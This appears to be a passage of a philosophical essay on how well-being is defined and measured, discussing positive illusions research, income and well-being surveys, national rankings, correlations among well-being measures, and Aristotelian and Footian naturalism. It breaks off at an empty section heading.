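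Some of the evidence about control comes from gambling, where people think they have more control over dice they throw themselves. As for optimism, people typically think they are more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job, earn a good salary and have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident or become a victim of crime.

Taylor and Brown noticed an apparent exception to all three illusions. People who were moderately depressed or had low self-esteem seemed to have a more balanced view of themselves, more realistic ideas about their control over events, and fewer rosy expectations. Most theories of mental health had predicted the reverse.

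### Taking accuracy off the list

To show that illusions are good for mental health, Taylor and Brown needed criteria for mental health. Many formal definitions included accurate self-perception, which they excluded, writing that "we must subtract this particular one". Of the remaining criteria, they examined contentment, the ability to care for other people, and the capacity for productive and creative work.

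Taylor and Brown found some evidence in favour of illusions on each of these. People who think well of themselves, feel in control and expect a happy future are more likely to say they are happy. Children with high opinions of themselves are more popular. People who expect to succeed work longer and harder at a task, and so sometimes succeed where a realist would have given up. Taylor and Brown admitted that most of this evidence was correlational, but they also described an experiment in which psychologists arranged for people to succeed or fail at a task, then led them to credit or blame either themselves or the task. People were in a better mood if they credited themselves for success and blamed the task for failure. The experimenters controlled the explanations, so a naturally cheerful temperament could not account for the result. But we can learn little from one laboratory task about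 whether a lifetime of such explanations is healthy.

Psychologists have a good reason to leave accuracy out of the definition of mental health. If the definition includes accuracy, illusions count against mental health automatically, and nobody needs an experiment to show it. A psychologist who wants to know whether illusions make people contented or productive has to measure contentment and productivity separately from accuracy. But her results are then only about contentment and productivity. To draw a conclusion about mental health as a whole, she has to assume that accuracy is no part of it, which is the point in dispute. In the invented example, this assumption gives self-knowledge no weight, which puts the flattered people ahead.

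The list also changed in less obvious ways. Jahoda's first group covered attitudes towards oneself, including whether they are correct. In Taylor and Brown's summary, it became "positive attitudes toward the self", which a person can have because they are mistaken about themselves. They also cited her review to support happiness as a criterion, though she had accepted it only as a disposition. Their phrase, "the ability to be happy", does sound like a disposition, but much of their evidence is people's reports of how happy they currently are.

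### The appeal to most people

In a later article, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, Taylor and Brown (1994) argued explicitly that since most people do not have entirely accurate views of themselves and the world, accuracy is not essential for mental health. "Otherwise," they wrote, "most people would have to be classified as unhealthy."

The argument requires that most people be mentally healthy, which none of the experiments on illusions established. Taylor and Brown seem to have thought this too obvious to need support. But most of Jahoda's hungry people were wrong about the food. Most adults have had some tooth decay, yet dentists still consider sound teeth essential to dental health. Taylor and Brown in effect removed one of Jahoda's criteria for mental health by using a statistical standard that she had rejected.

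They might reply that "healthy" meant only "not ill". Most people are probably healthy in that sense, and it would follow that a person can avoid mental illness without being entirely accurate. That conclusion is plausible but modest. Jahoda asked only for relative freedom from distortion, and her subject was positive mental health, which people can have to different degrees. Someone who thinks accuracy makes people healthier can agree that most people are healthy enough and still think they would be healthier with fewer illusions.

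### Objections to the data

The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block published a critique, *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?*, in 1994, and Taylor and Brown replied in their second article. In *Is Realism Really Bad for You?* (2008), the philosopher Neera Badhwar draws on Colvin and Block's objections and adds several of her own.

Some of these objections concern whether the illusions exist. In the experiment with observers, undergraduates rated participants they had watched only briefly, and they hardly agreed with each other about the participants' faults. They had also been misled into thinking that all the participants were depressed, when only one of three groups was. Their ratings may have been too low, in which case the participants' higher ratings of themselves were not necessarily illusions. Colvin and Block pointed out that in the experiments on control they examined,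 non-depressed people overestimated their influence only at the start. In another study, slight changes to the procedure reversed the usual pattern, so that depressed people overestimated their control.

Colvin and Block also suggested that students at elite universities may be right to think they are better than most people. Taylor and Brown rightly replied that admission to a university does not show that someone is kinder, warmer or more sincere than average, and that students also rate themselves above others at the same university. People with a serious disease likewise tend to rate themselves above other patients with that disease.

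Badhwar rightly objects that such figures do not prove that most people have illusions. If 60 per cent of people think they are happier than 60 per cent of people, 40 per cent of the population can be right, so only 20 per cent has to be wrong. However, 20 per cent is a minimum. If people's opinions had nothing to do with how happy they were, 36 per cent of the population would be wrong, which is more than half of those who made the claim.

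The most damaging objection is that the depressed people may not have been realists. By 1994, some studies had found that depressed people see themselves accurately, and others had found that they are too hard on themselves. Taylor and Brown conceded that the findings were mixed but said this did not matter, because their theory was about healthy people, and healthy people are positively biased. Badhwar replies that it does matter, because to show that illusions are better for people than realism, one has to compare people who have illusions with realists. If the depressed people were too pessimistic, the comparison showed only that flattering illusions are better than unflattering ones.

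Taylor and Brown thought their case had become stronger since 1988, because researchers had studied people with cancer, heart disease and HIV as well as college students. In one study, Taylor and her colleagues asked gay men how far they agreed with six optimistic statements about AIDS, including that their immune systems were better at fighting the virus than other gay men's. Men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they did not. The more optimistic men also did more to look after their health and were less inclined to cope by avoiding the problem.

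Badhwar points out that on a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores were 1.94 for the men with HIV and 1.72 for the men without it, so on average both groups disagreed with the optimistic statements. On other questions, the men with HIV said they were at greater risk and had less control. The researchers themselves suggested that these men had become more optimistic because they had decided to take care of themselves. If so, good coping produced the optimism, at least at first, rather than resulting from it.

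Another difficulty is that the same people often supply both of the ratings being correlated. If some people describe themselves generously whatever the question, they will score high on both self-regard and happiness, and the two scores will correlate even if neither affects the other. Badhwar observes that in the surveys Taylor and Brown cite, 60 per cent of people said they were happier than most. By Taylor and Brown's own reasoning, we should suspect that this reflects an illusion about happiness.

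Badhwar goes further and argues that people who are deluded about their abilities and prospects must also be deluded about how happy they are. That doesn't follow, because a man can correctly think he is in good spirits while wrongly thinking he is happier than his neighbours. The narrower point about ratings still stands, but researchers can address it by asking friends or trained observers to judge how happy people are, or by recording what people do instead of what they say about themselves.

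### Objections to the criteria

Better data would not answer all of Colvin and Block's complaints. They said it is unsurprising, and perhaps true by definition, that people with high self-esteem, a sense of control and hope for the future are happier than people without them. Taylor and Brown accepted that good moods and positive self-views, as criteria for mental health, overlapped with the illusions, but said, correctly, that productive work was clearly distinct. But in 1988 they had called the evidence that illusions directly affect intellectual functioning "sparse", and they relied mainly on studies of motivation and persistence.

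Colvin and Block also argued that Taylor and Brown's measure of mental health was unacceptable. This puzzled Taylor and Brown, because they had taken their criteria from the literature, where experts largely agreed on them. But those experts had also largely agreed that accurate perception was a criterion. One of Taylor and Brown's sources was a 1980 textbook by Sidney Jourard and Ted Landsman, who called realistic perception one of two preconditions for developing a healthy personality. Taylor and Brown accepted the consensus on contentment and productive work but rejected it on accuracy because most people's perceptions are inaccurate.

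They said that only mild illusions are beneficial and that extreme ones can be harmful. They also cited experiments in which people had fewer illusions while making a decision than while carrying it out, which would allow someone to choose a career realistically and then pursue it with too much confidence. This makes the theory more believable as an account of what helps people get things done. It does not affect the view that seeing oneself accurately is healthy in itself, since someone who holds that view can agree that a little overconfidence is useful.

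Colvin and Block published further evidence with David Funder in 1995. Badhwar reports that they found people with overly positive views of themselves had poor social skills and were psychologically maladjusted, both five years before and five years after the researchers assessed those views. Illusions that developed later can't have caused the earlier problems, though both may have had a common cause. This finding is compatible with the claim that people with illusions say they are happy, so an overall verdict on their mental health would again depend on how much weight reported happiness gets relative to social skills and psychological adjustment.

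### Badhwar's defence of realism

Badhwar defines a realistic person as someone who wants to know the important facts of her life, knows many of them, and judges herself by standards that human beings can meet. Badhwar thinks that realism is both a means to happiness and a part of it. She uses "happiness" to mean what Aristotle called eudaimonia, which she describes as subjective fulfilment in an objectively worthwhile life.

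The claim that realism is a means to fulfilment is empirical. Badhwar cites two studies as evidence that some people are both more realistic and happier than those with illusions. She also describes Catherine Royce, a dancer who learned she had a disease that would eventually leave her unable to move, speak or breathe. Royce had no illusions about this. When she could no longer type, she learned to use voice recognition software and wrote more than before. Her case shows that a person can be realistic and fulfilled in dreadful circumstances, but not how often this happens.

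Badhwar offers other arguments that she thinks do not depend on further research. If realists are depressed, she says, either they are depressed by temperament, or their lives really are depressing, or they judge themselves by unrealistic standards and so are not fully realistic. She concludes that realism is not to blame in any of these cases. But a man whose life has gone badly might be more cheerful if he failed to notice, and we would need evidence about people like him to know whether he would be.

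She is also wrong that it is incoherent to claim that illusions help people grow. She argues that people who overlook their faults have less reason to correct them, but people who overestimate their abilities may attempt harder things and learn more from them, as the psychologist Albert Bandura suggested in a passage that Taylor and Brown quote. For example, a novelist might never write a second draft if she knew exactly how bad her first one was. Whether overconfidence or complacency has the larger effect is a question for psychologists.

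The claim that realism is part of a good life is different. Badhwar thinks that a man with disloyal friends and mediocre work is unhappy, in her sense of the word, even if he is sure that his friends are loyal and his work is excellent. A study showing that such men are cheerful and productive would not refute her, because she already grants that he feels fulfilled. To support her view, she reports that however attractive she makes Nozick's experience machine sound, she has never persuaded more than 5 per cent of her undergraduates or 10 per cent of her graduate students to sign up. These figures are evidence of which life people judge to be better, and they support her view only if such judgments are a guide to what is good for people.

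Even so, Badhwar does not think that knowing the truth is always best. She thinks a parent is better off not knowing how brutally an only child died if learning it would simply crush them. So she gives realism limited weight, and evidence could affect how she weighs it in other cases. If Taylor and Brown were right that illusions make people kinder, more open and more productive, realism would often deprive people of things Badhwar also considers worthwhile. She says this would undermine her claim that realism is part of happiness, but that concedes too much, because something can be part of a good life even if it limits other good things, as friendship does when it leaves less time for achievement. The evidence would show how much people give up by being realistic, which is the sort of help Smith expected from research.

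## Where measures of well-being disagree and where they agree

Premise 3 of the argument about criteria was that rival criteria count the same data differently. The dispute about illusions supports this premise but might be unusual. Some very large surveys have measured the same people's well-being in more than one way, which shows how often the choice of measure changes the answer.

### Income

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and said, yes or no, whether they had experienced various feelings during much of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and smiling to score positive feeling, averaged worry and sadness to score what they called "blue" feeling, and treated stress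 separately.

Ladder ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so doubling a household's income went with about the same rise in the rating whether the household was poor or rich. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. People in households earning over $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 of a point higher than people in households earning $90,000 to $120,000, but the two groups' feelings hardly differed. If these differences reflect the effects of income, a life satisfaction theorist should think that a better-paid job would benefit a lawyer earning $100,000, and a hedonist should think it would not.

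Much of this disagreement came from the yes-or-no questions, so it illustrates premise 3 less well than it first seemed to. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million answers he found no plateau, and feelings improved with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. His participants were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the census.

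Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they found the plateau only among the unhappiest 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. Among the happiest, feelings improved faster above $100,000 than below it. The earlier study had seemed to show a plateau for everyone because the average score for positive feeling at high incomes was already 89 per cent of the maximum, so the questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. They compare this to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass, which therefore cannot be used to measure differences in intelligence among them.

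The income plateau is therefore much weaker evidence for premise 3 than it once seemed. For most people, higher income goes with both better feelings and greater satisfaction at every level Killingsworth studied. Income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09), but both correlations are weak. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

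Other research has not settled how money and daily feelings are related. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes analyses of an American time-use survey and a German panel survey that found no relationship between money and daily feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), which covers 33 European countries, found that people in richer economies felt better and were more satisfied, and suggested that earlier work had obscured this by using cruder questions about feelings. So when two measures disagree, the first thing to check is whether one of them is a bad measure. Premise 3 needs cases in which the measures disagree even though each accurately measures what it is meant to.

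### Company, education and children

Kahneman and Deaton's other results provide some better candidates. They compared how strongly each circumstance was associated with well-being against the association for high income, defined as at least $4,000 a month. People who had spent the whole previous day without friends or family scored lower on positive feeling than those who hadn't, and this gap was seven times the gap between people with high and low incomes. On the ladder, the gap for being alone was only three quarters of the gap for income. Headaches showed a similar pattern. An official deciding whether loneliness or low income was the bigger problem would get opposite answers from the two measures.

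She should be careful with these figures. Kahneman and Deaton note that the headache and the day alone may seem more important than they are because they happened on the same day as the feelings. And if the questions about feelings mainly detect unhappiness, they will give most weight to whatever makes people miserable. However, better questions would probably not remove the difference altogether, because someone judging her life as a whole has less reason to consider yesterday's headache.

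In some cases the measures give conflicting results. College graduates rated their lives higher than similar people without degrees, but reported more stress. Women rated their lives slightly higher than men did and reported slightly more positive feeling, but also more sadness, worry and stress. Someone who wants to know whether graduates are doing better has to decide whether stress is bad for people in itself or only when it makes them less satisfied with their lives.

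Children are another example. People with children at home reported more stress, sadness and worry than otherwise similar people, and the difference in stress was about two and a half times the difference between people with high and low incomes. They rated their lives a little lower, but their positive feelings were very slightly higher. None of these measures covers meaning or purpose. A mother who thinks raising children gives her life meaning, and that meaning is part of her well-being, could accept every figure and still object that the survey omitted her main reason for having children.

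### Ranking countries

The choice of measure most visibly affects rankings of countries. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, whom the researchers plan to question every year for five years. The survey includes the ten questions of VanderWeele's flourishing index and two more, on how often people worry about monthly expenses and how often they worry about safety, food or housing.

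VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is a constituent of well-being or only a cause, so they publish the averages both with and without the financial questions. Including those questions moves India from twelfth to nineteenth and Sweden from eighteenth to thirteenth. The published averages imply that Indians scored about 4.1 out of 10 on the financial questions and Swedes about 7.4. Both rankings use the same answers, but the researchers changed the weight of financial security from zero to one sixth, as the psychologist in the invented example changed the weight of self-knowledge. However, only about a quarter of a point separates tenth place from nineteenth, so a small change in the index can move a country in the middle of the table several places.

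Replacing the index with a single question has a much larger effect. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) presents the *World Happiness Report 2026* rankings, which use ladder ratings from 2023 to 2025. Indonesia, which scores highest on both versions of the flourishing index, ranks 87th out of 147 countries, while Sweden ranks fifth. The table shows how some of the 22 places in the Global Flourishing Study rank against each other on each measure.

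| Rank among the 22 places | Index without finances | Index with finances | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Israel | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Egypt | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| India | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| United States | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Sweden | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 13 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all 22 places, the correlation between the two versions of the index is 0.88. The correlation between the ladder and the index is −0.09 without the financial questions and 0.02 with them, so a country's rank on one is practically useless for predicting its rank on the other. Some of this discrepancy may arise because Gallup collected the two sets of data from different people and partly in different years.

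Even questions that look interchangeable can give different results. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026) uses answers from the Global Flourishing Study to compare two questions that ask people to evaluate their lives. One possible reason for the difference is that the picture of a ladder makes people think about status or money, whereas a question about satisfaction does not.

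Helliwell and colleagues say they use the ladder because answers to it are more stable than reports of emotions, vary more between countries, and are easier to explain by people's circumstances. These are good reasons to find the ladder convenient, but incomes are also stable, different between countries and fairly easy to explain, and nobody takes this to show that well-being consists of income. Helliwell and colleagues also say that any index would reflect researchers' judgments about what to include, and that they would rather let respondents judge. That reason is principled, but as Prinzing pointed out, it is also a value judgment.

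VanderWeele found the national ranking the most surprising result of his study. According to the Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn't everything* (2025), he thinks it offers strong evidence that financial circumstances alone do not guarantee flourishing. The ladder supports that modest claim too, since Costa Rica ranks fourth on it, ahead of Switzerland and the United States. But Kahneman and Deaton report that countries' average ladder ratings rise in step with the logarithm of their national income, whereas the flourishing ranking could suggest that national wealth makes little difference.

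Meaning seems less closely tied to money than the rest of the index. Across the 22 places, adults whose families had found it very difficult to get by financially scored 0.27 lower on flourishing than adults whose families had got by, after VanderWeele and colleagues allowed for other childhood circumstances. For meaning and purpose alone, the pattern sometimes reversed. Americans whose families had found it difficult to get by reported more meaning as adults, and Poles whose families had lived comfortably reported less. Respondents may have recalled their childhoods inaccurately, and these results come from particular countries, so they don't establish a general rule. Still, they suggest that judging well-being by meaning could lead to a different conclusion about a poor childhood than judging it by satisfaction or health.

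The measures also disagree about whether life is getting better. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average ladder ratings rose significantly in 79 of the 136 countries that Helliwell and colleagues compared, and fell significantly in 41. Yet worry, sadness and anger, taken together, are becoming more common in every region of the world. A hedonist who cared mainly about avoiding bad feelings would therefore judge these trends less favorably than someone who relied on the ladder.

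### How closely the measures agree

A psychologist might reply that these cases are exceptions and that measures of well-being usually agree. She could argue that national averages are a poor test because people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Among individuals, those who score high on one measure tend to score high on the others. Even in Kahneman and Deaton's study, 11 of the 15 circumstances examined besides income were associated with better scores on all four measures or worse scores on all four. If that is typical, psychologists can leave the choice of criterion to philosophers and use the shortest questionnaire.

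*Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) tested this reply more thoroughly than earlier studies had, by measuring five types of well-being in the same people. Its three online samples had 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly from Britain and the United States. Participants rated their typical feelings and their satisfaction with their lives, and answered a questionnaire about eudaimonia, with statements such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential."

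The researchers invented a new measure for desire theories. In two of the three groups, participants listed the six most important things they wanted in life and rated how far they were getting each one. When Margolis and colleagues first tried this, family was among the most common answers, so raising children should increase many people's scores on this measure in a way it would not on a question about stress. Finally, the Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale covered wealth, beauty, sex and social status, which many people want but philosophers tend to leave off their lists of what makes a life go well.

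Random errors in people's answers make two questionnaires correlate less strongly than the things they measure. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. For example, if the reliabilities are 0.93 and 0.78, an observed correlation of 0.61 becomes 0.72.

After this correction, the correlations between the five types ranged from 0.50, between feelings and being rich and sexy, to 0.79, between feelings and life satisfaction. Eudaimonia correlated at 0.72 with life satisfaction and 0.62 with feelings. A statistical analysis suggested that a single general factor accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores across all five types. This supports the psychologist's reply, because it suggests that some people generally do well and others badly, whichever measure she uses.

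Disabato and others went further in a 2016 study cited by Margolis and colleagues, arguing that measures of pleasant feeling and of eudaimonic well-being correlate too closely for psychologists to tell the two apart in their data. A few of Margolis and colleagues' own correlations are close to 1. The extent to which people were getting what they wanted correlated at 0.98 with how satisfied they were about it, and that satisfaction correlated at 0.93 with satisfaction with life.

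### Why the correlations may be too high

Some of the agreement comes from questionnaires that overlap. Ryff's scales are meant to measure good functioning, but one item is about being pleased with how one's life has gone, which is practically a question about life satisfaction. It is not surprising, then, that the scales correlated at 0.85 with life satisfaction in Margolis and colleagues' study, while the team's own eudaimonia questionnaire, designed to match what philosophers mean, correlated at 0.72. The correlation of 0.98 arose partly because the researchers asked participants to review their ratings of how far they were getting what they wanted just before asking how satisfied they were about it.

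Another problem, besides shared wording, is that the same person supplies all the ratings. As in the research on illusions, some people may describe themselves generously whatever the question is about. Margolis and colleagues included a questionnaire designed to detect this tendency, and it correlated at 0.49 with pleasant feelings and 0.48 with eudaimonia. If we use these figures to control for the tendency, the correlation between feelings and eudaimonia falls from 0.62 to about 0.50. This adjustment may be too large. One statement on the questionnaire is "I am very confident of my judgments", and a person who is doing well might agree with it because it is true.

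How people report their feelings also matters. Margolis and colleagues asked participants how they typically felt, and Killingsworth points out that people who sum up their feelings over a period may be doing something similar to evaluating their lives. This could make feelings and evaluations seem more closely related than they are. Kahneman and Deaton's survey asked about feelings only on the previous day, and none of the correlations between those feelings and the ladder reached 0.31. But that figure is probably too low, because one day is a poor sample of a person's feelings and yes-or-no answers are crude. The real correlation between how people feel over the years and how they evaluate their lives could be anywhere between 0.31 and 0.79.

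The difficulty is greater for objective theories, since all these figures concern what people believe about themselves. Even if we know how strongly satisfaction correlates with people's belief that they have realised their potential, we might know little about how strongly it correlates with their actually having done so. Margolis and colleagues suggest asking well-informed acquaintances instead. This would be an improvement, though even a close friend might not know whether someone could have been a good composer.

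These doubts show that a very high correlation between two questionnaires can have causes other than a close connection between two kinds of well-being, though the true correlations may still be high.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Two measures of well-being that correlate at 0.79 can still rank many pairs of people differently. If scores on two measures follow the usual bell curve and correlate at *r*, the measures will rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders in a proportion arccos(*r*)/π of cases. That is 21 per cent for feelings and life satisfaction (*r* = 0.79) and 29 per cent for feelings and eudaimonia (*r* = 0.62), compared with 50 per cent if the order were decided by tossing a coin. Even at a correlation of 0.95, which many psychologists would treat as near identity, the measures would rank about one pair in ten differently.

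Margolis and colleagues give examples of people whose well-being the measures might rate differently. A monk who whips himself may be entirely satisfied with a painful and outwardly unproductive life, and a creative genius whom everyone loves may be miserable because she falls short of her own ambitions. Such people may be rare in an online sample from Britain and the United States. But these are the people philosophers disagree about, so a method that works well for everyone else does little to resolve the dispute.

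A high correlation between two measures of well-being also doesn't guarantee that they will correlate similarly with other things. If two measures correlate at *r*, a third variable can be uncorrelated with one and still correlate with the other at up to √(1 − *r*²). When *r* is 0.95, that limit is 0.31, more than three times the correlation Killingsworth found between income and feelings. Most of the correlations that interest researchers are small, so two measures can describe people almost identically and still lead to different conclusions about how money, religion or marriage relates to well-being.

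Margolis and colleagues found such a difference for open-mindedness, which correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only 0.07 with life satisfaction and 0.12 with feelings. A parent deciding whether to encourage her child's curiosity would find some support in the eudaimonia scores but very little in the others. People with psychopathic traits scored lower on eudaimonia, with a correlation of −0.40, but psychopathy was unrelated to scores on the "rich and sexy" scale. Manipulative people scored slightly higher than others on that scale, though they may have exaggerated their answers.

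Suppose, however, that in some town the people with the best friendships were always the most satisfied, so that both measures ranked everyone in the same order. A life satisfaction theorist and someone who thinks well-being consists of friendship would always agree about which of two residents was doing better. But if a company began selling a pill that made lonely people satisfied with being lonely, the two would disagree about whether taking it was good for a lonely person. The correlation could not settle that disagreement, because it described the town before the pill arrived. It also could not show whether satisfaction or friendship had been worth having for its own sake before then.

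Combining the measures does not avoid this problem. A researcher who averages feelings, satisfaction, fulfilled desires and achievements treats all of them as parts of well-being and gives each a weight. Margolis and colleagues call this a philosophical commitment to "even-handed pluralism". It may be right, but the correlations do not support it over hedonism, because a hedonist would also expect people who feel good to get more of what they want and to be satisfied with their lives.

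### Where agreement is enough

Many practical questions can be answered without settling what well-being is. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, people with chronic illnesses, people caring for elderly or disabled relatives, and people who had spent the day alone did worse on all four measures. A health service that wants to know whether these groups need help can use any of them. Comparisons between countries with very large differences don't require settling the question either. Finland averages 7.8 on the ladder and Afghanistan 1.4, and it is hard to think of a serious theory of well-being on which Afghans are doing better.

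Measures of well-being can agree enough to support a conclusion even when one component points the other way. VanderWeele and colleagues report that adults who were abused as children volunteer more, give more to charity and help strangers more often. Someone who thinks generosity is part of a person's own well-being can accept this without concluding that abuse benefits children, because the same adults score lower on the index as a whole and report less meaning in their lives. She would have to give generosity enormous weight to conclude otherwise.

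A rough measure is also good enough if someone will correct its mistakes. A doctor with a thousand patients might use a single question about life satisfaction to choose a hundred to telephone. She will miss some people who are satisfied but doing badly, and call others who turn out to be fine, but she will reach more of those who need her than if she had chosen at random. She can find out what is wrong when she talks to them. Deciding who gets treatment from the score alone would be much less reasonable.

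Policies are easy to compare if one does better on every plausible measure, which is why Alexandrova recommends checking a finding against all the main conceptions of well-being. They are harder to compare if a policy improves one thing and worsens another, such as a longer working week that raises incomes but leaves people less time with friends. The comparison then depends on the relative sizes of the effects, and these were what varied most between measures in Kahneman and Deaton's study.

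The correlations are least useful to anyone trying to raise a score. Satisfied employees may now also tend to feel well, get on with their colleagues and do work they are proud of. But if an employer paid managers for each extra point of satisfaction, the managers would have a reason to hire cheerful people or persuade staff to expect less from their jobs. Satisfaction scores could then rise while the things that used to rise with them stayed the same.

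## Human nature and biology as the source of the criterion

A gardener can tell that an oak is doing badly without holding any theory of the good, because she knows that oaks need strong roots and can see that this one's are rotting. If facts about the human species worked the same way, researchers could use them to choose among rival criteria of well-being without already relying on one, and premise 4 of the argument about criteria would be false. Whether self-knowledge matters as much as contentment would then depend on what sort of animal we are. But the proposal works only if someone can describe the species without first deciding what a good human life contains.

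### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle's version, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, runs roughly as follows:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is whatever is distinctive of human life. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, so it must be activity guided by reason.
4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the appropriate excellences, or virtues.
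5. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue.

The first premise conflates being a good member of one's kind with having what is good for oneself. Aristotle says that excellence makes a horse good at running, carrying its rider and facing the enemy. Those qualities make it a good warhorse, but a horse that fled from battle might live longer.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams explains that Aristotle could assert the second premise because Aristotle believed each kind of thing has an ideal form of functioning, which fits together with that of other things. Modern biologists do not believe this. They still say that hearts and kidneys have functions, but it is much less clear that a whole person has one.

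The third premise requires a way to identify the human function. Aristotle looks for what is unique to human beings. Fletcher, in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being*, points out that on this test there would be no human nature at all if no capacity were unique to us. The test also admits too much, because many things are unique to us, including tax evasion. Anyone who includes reasoning but excludes tax evasion must be using some standard besides uniqueness.

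*Morality and Virtue* (Copp and Sobel, 2004) quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who thinks that a thing's function cannot just be what it statistically tends to do, because that would have no plausible connection with excellence. He suggests reading "function" as "what it is the business of" the thing to do. This makes the connection with excellence easy to see, but nobody can learn what a person's business is by observation alone.

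### Foot and the defective wolf

Philippa Foot tried to rebuild the argument without Aristotle's cosmology. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she began with a point about grammar, which she credited to Peter Geach, that we can't know whether a thing is good without knowing what kind of thing we are judging it as. In this respect "good" is like "large" and unlike "red". We can tell that something is red without knowing what it is, but what we took for a large mouse may turn out to be a small rat. Similarly, a book may be bad as philosophy but good as a sleep aid.

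Foot thought that the standard for living things comes from the life of their species. A gull that cannot pick out the cry of its own chick has defective hearing, and an owl that cannot see in the dark has defective sight. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not hunt with it is also defective. These judgments do not depend on anyone wanting anything from the animals.

The philosopher Stephen Brown defends this approach in *Really Naturalizing Virtue* (2005) and sets out its procedure. We first describe the life cycle of the species, including its ends, and how its members characteristically achieve those ends. We then derive norms from that description and apply them to individuals. Oaks need strong roots, so an oak with weak roots is defective. Likewise, human beings need to be able to count on each other's promises, so a person who breaks promises is defective. Foot wrote that virtues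 have a necessary part in human life "as do stings in the life of bees".

Foot can't mean "Wolves hunt in packs" as a statistical description. Brown notes that if most people became cruel and dishonest, a statistical standard would make cruelty and dishonesty normal, and that the people we admire most are already statistically unusual. He therefore takes a species' life form to include what is biologically normal for it. Biological normality depends on function, so a heart that fails to pump is abnormal even in a population where most hearts are failing.

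Function alone does not tell us what counts as a defect either. Foot and Hursthouse imply that a slow snail is not defective, because snails escape predators by retreating into their shells. Copp and Sobel imagine one snail with an unusually strong shell that weighs no more than an ordinary one, and another quick enough to outrun one of its predators. Both differ from the typical snail, but the differences don't make either one worse. We judge the shell by whether it keeps the snail alive, so we also need to know which results count as success.

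The wolf raises a further problem for anyone who wants a criterion of well-being. It eats without risking a kick from an elk. It may be a bad wolf, but nothing in the description of its species implies that it is worse off. In *Perfection and Success* (2024), von Kriegstein says that Foot and Hursthouse are not really taking part in the debate about well-being, since their subject is what makes something good of its kind, and that they explicitly treat human nature as normative from the start. Foot did claim that only goodness can achieve a certain kind of happiness, but her claim allows that a bad person could have other kinds.

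### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) gives Foot's outline more content. According to Hursthouse, people who know about animals evaluate a social animal's parts, its operations and reactions, its actions, and its emotions and desires. They ask how well each of these contributes to four ends:

- the individual's survival
- the continuance of the species
- the individual's characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
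- the good functioning of the social group

The third end, enjoyment, seems closest to well-being as many people understand it. Brown, though sympathetic, argues that enjoyment and the functioning of the group are better seen as means to survival and reproduction. He does not propose his version as a criterion of well-being, but if someone used it as one, an eighty-year-old widow with arthritis would be badly off only insofar as the pain threatened her survival or her contribution to the species. The pain surely matters apart from those effects. Hursthouse avoids this result by counting enjoyment as an end in its own right, but that alone does not show that enjoyment belongs on the list.

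Human beings also live in so many different ways that Hursthouse doubts we can learn how to live from what people characteristically do. Brown thinks she exaggerates. He argues that people have the same nutritional needs even though their cuisines vary, and that careful observers often find more variation in other animals than anyone expected. For Hursthouse, the only characteristically human way of living is a rational way, meaning any way that we can *rightly* see as good. She accepts that very few people may live like this. This makes her description of the species openly evaluative, since no observer could find out what people rightly see as good by recording how they live.

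Hursthouse replies that the four ends still limit what can count as a virtue. Her example is the philosopher Peter Singer's recommendation that we care impartially about members of all species. She hesitantly concludes that such benevolence would not be a virtue, because it would probably do less than ordinary benevolence to help our species continue and our groups function well. Copp and Sobel think this puts her in a dilemma. If the conclusion follows from the four ends, then nature does determine how human beings should live, which she had denied. If it does not, she has given up Foot's approach and is left with the advice to do whatever we have reason to do.

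Hursthouse also claims that the virtues usually benefit the people who have them. She considers them the most reliable route to a flourishing life, though not a guaranteed one, much as not smoking is a reliable route to health. Copp and Sobel object that she cannot check this generalisation the way doctors can check the one about smoking. Doctors can identify non-smokers first and then find out whether they are healthier, but Hursthouse defines the virtues partly by the benefit they bring. Copp and Sobel also think there are predictable exceptions, such as a privileged person in a slave-owning society who would lose a long and enjoyable life by speaking out.

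One could answer that such a person is not truly flourishing, however content he seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes eudaimonia as "avowedly, a moralized or value-laden concept of happiness", and notes that people with different views of human life may have no shared external standard for settling disputes about it. This answer keeps virtue linked to flourishing, but it means that biology cannot establish the link.

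### Which biologist should we ask?

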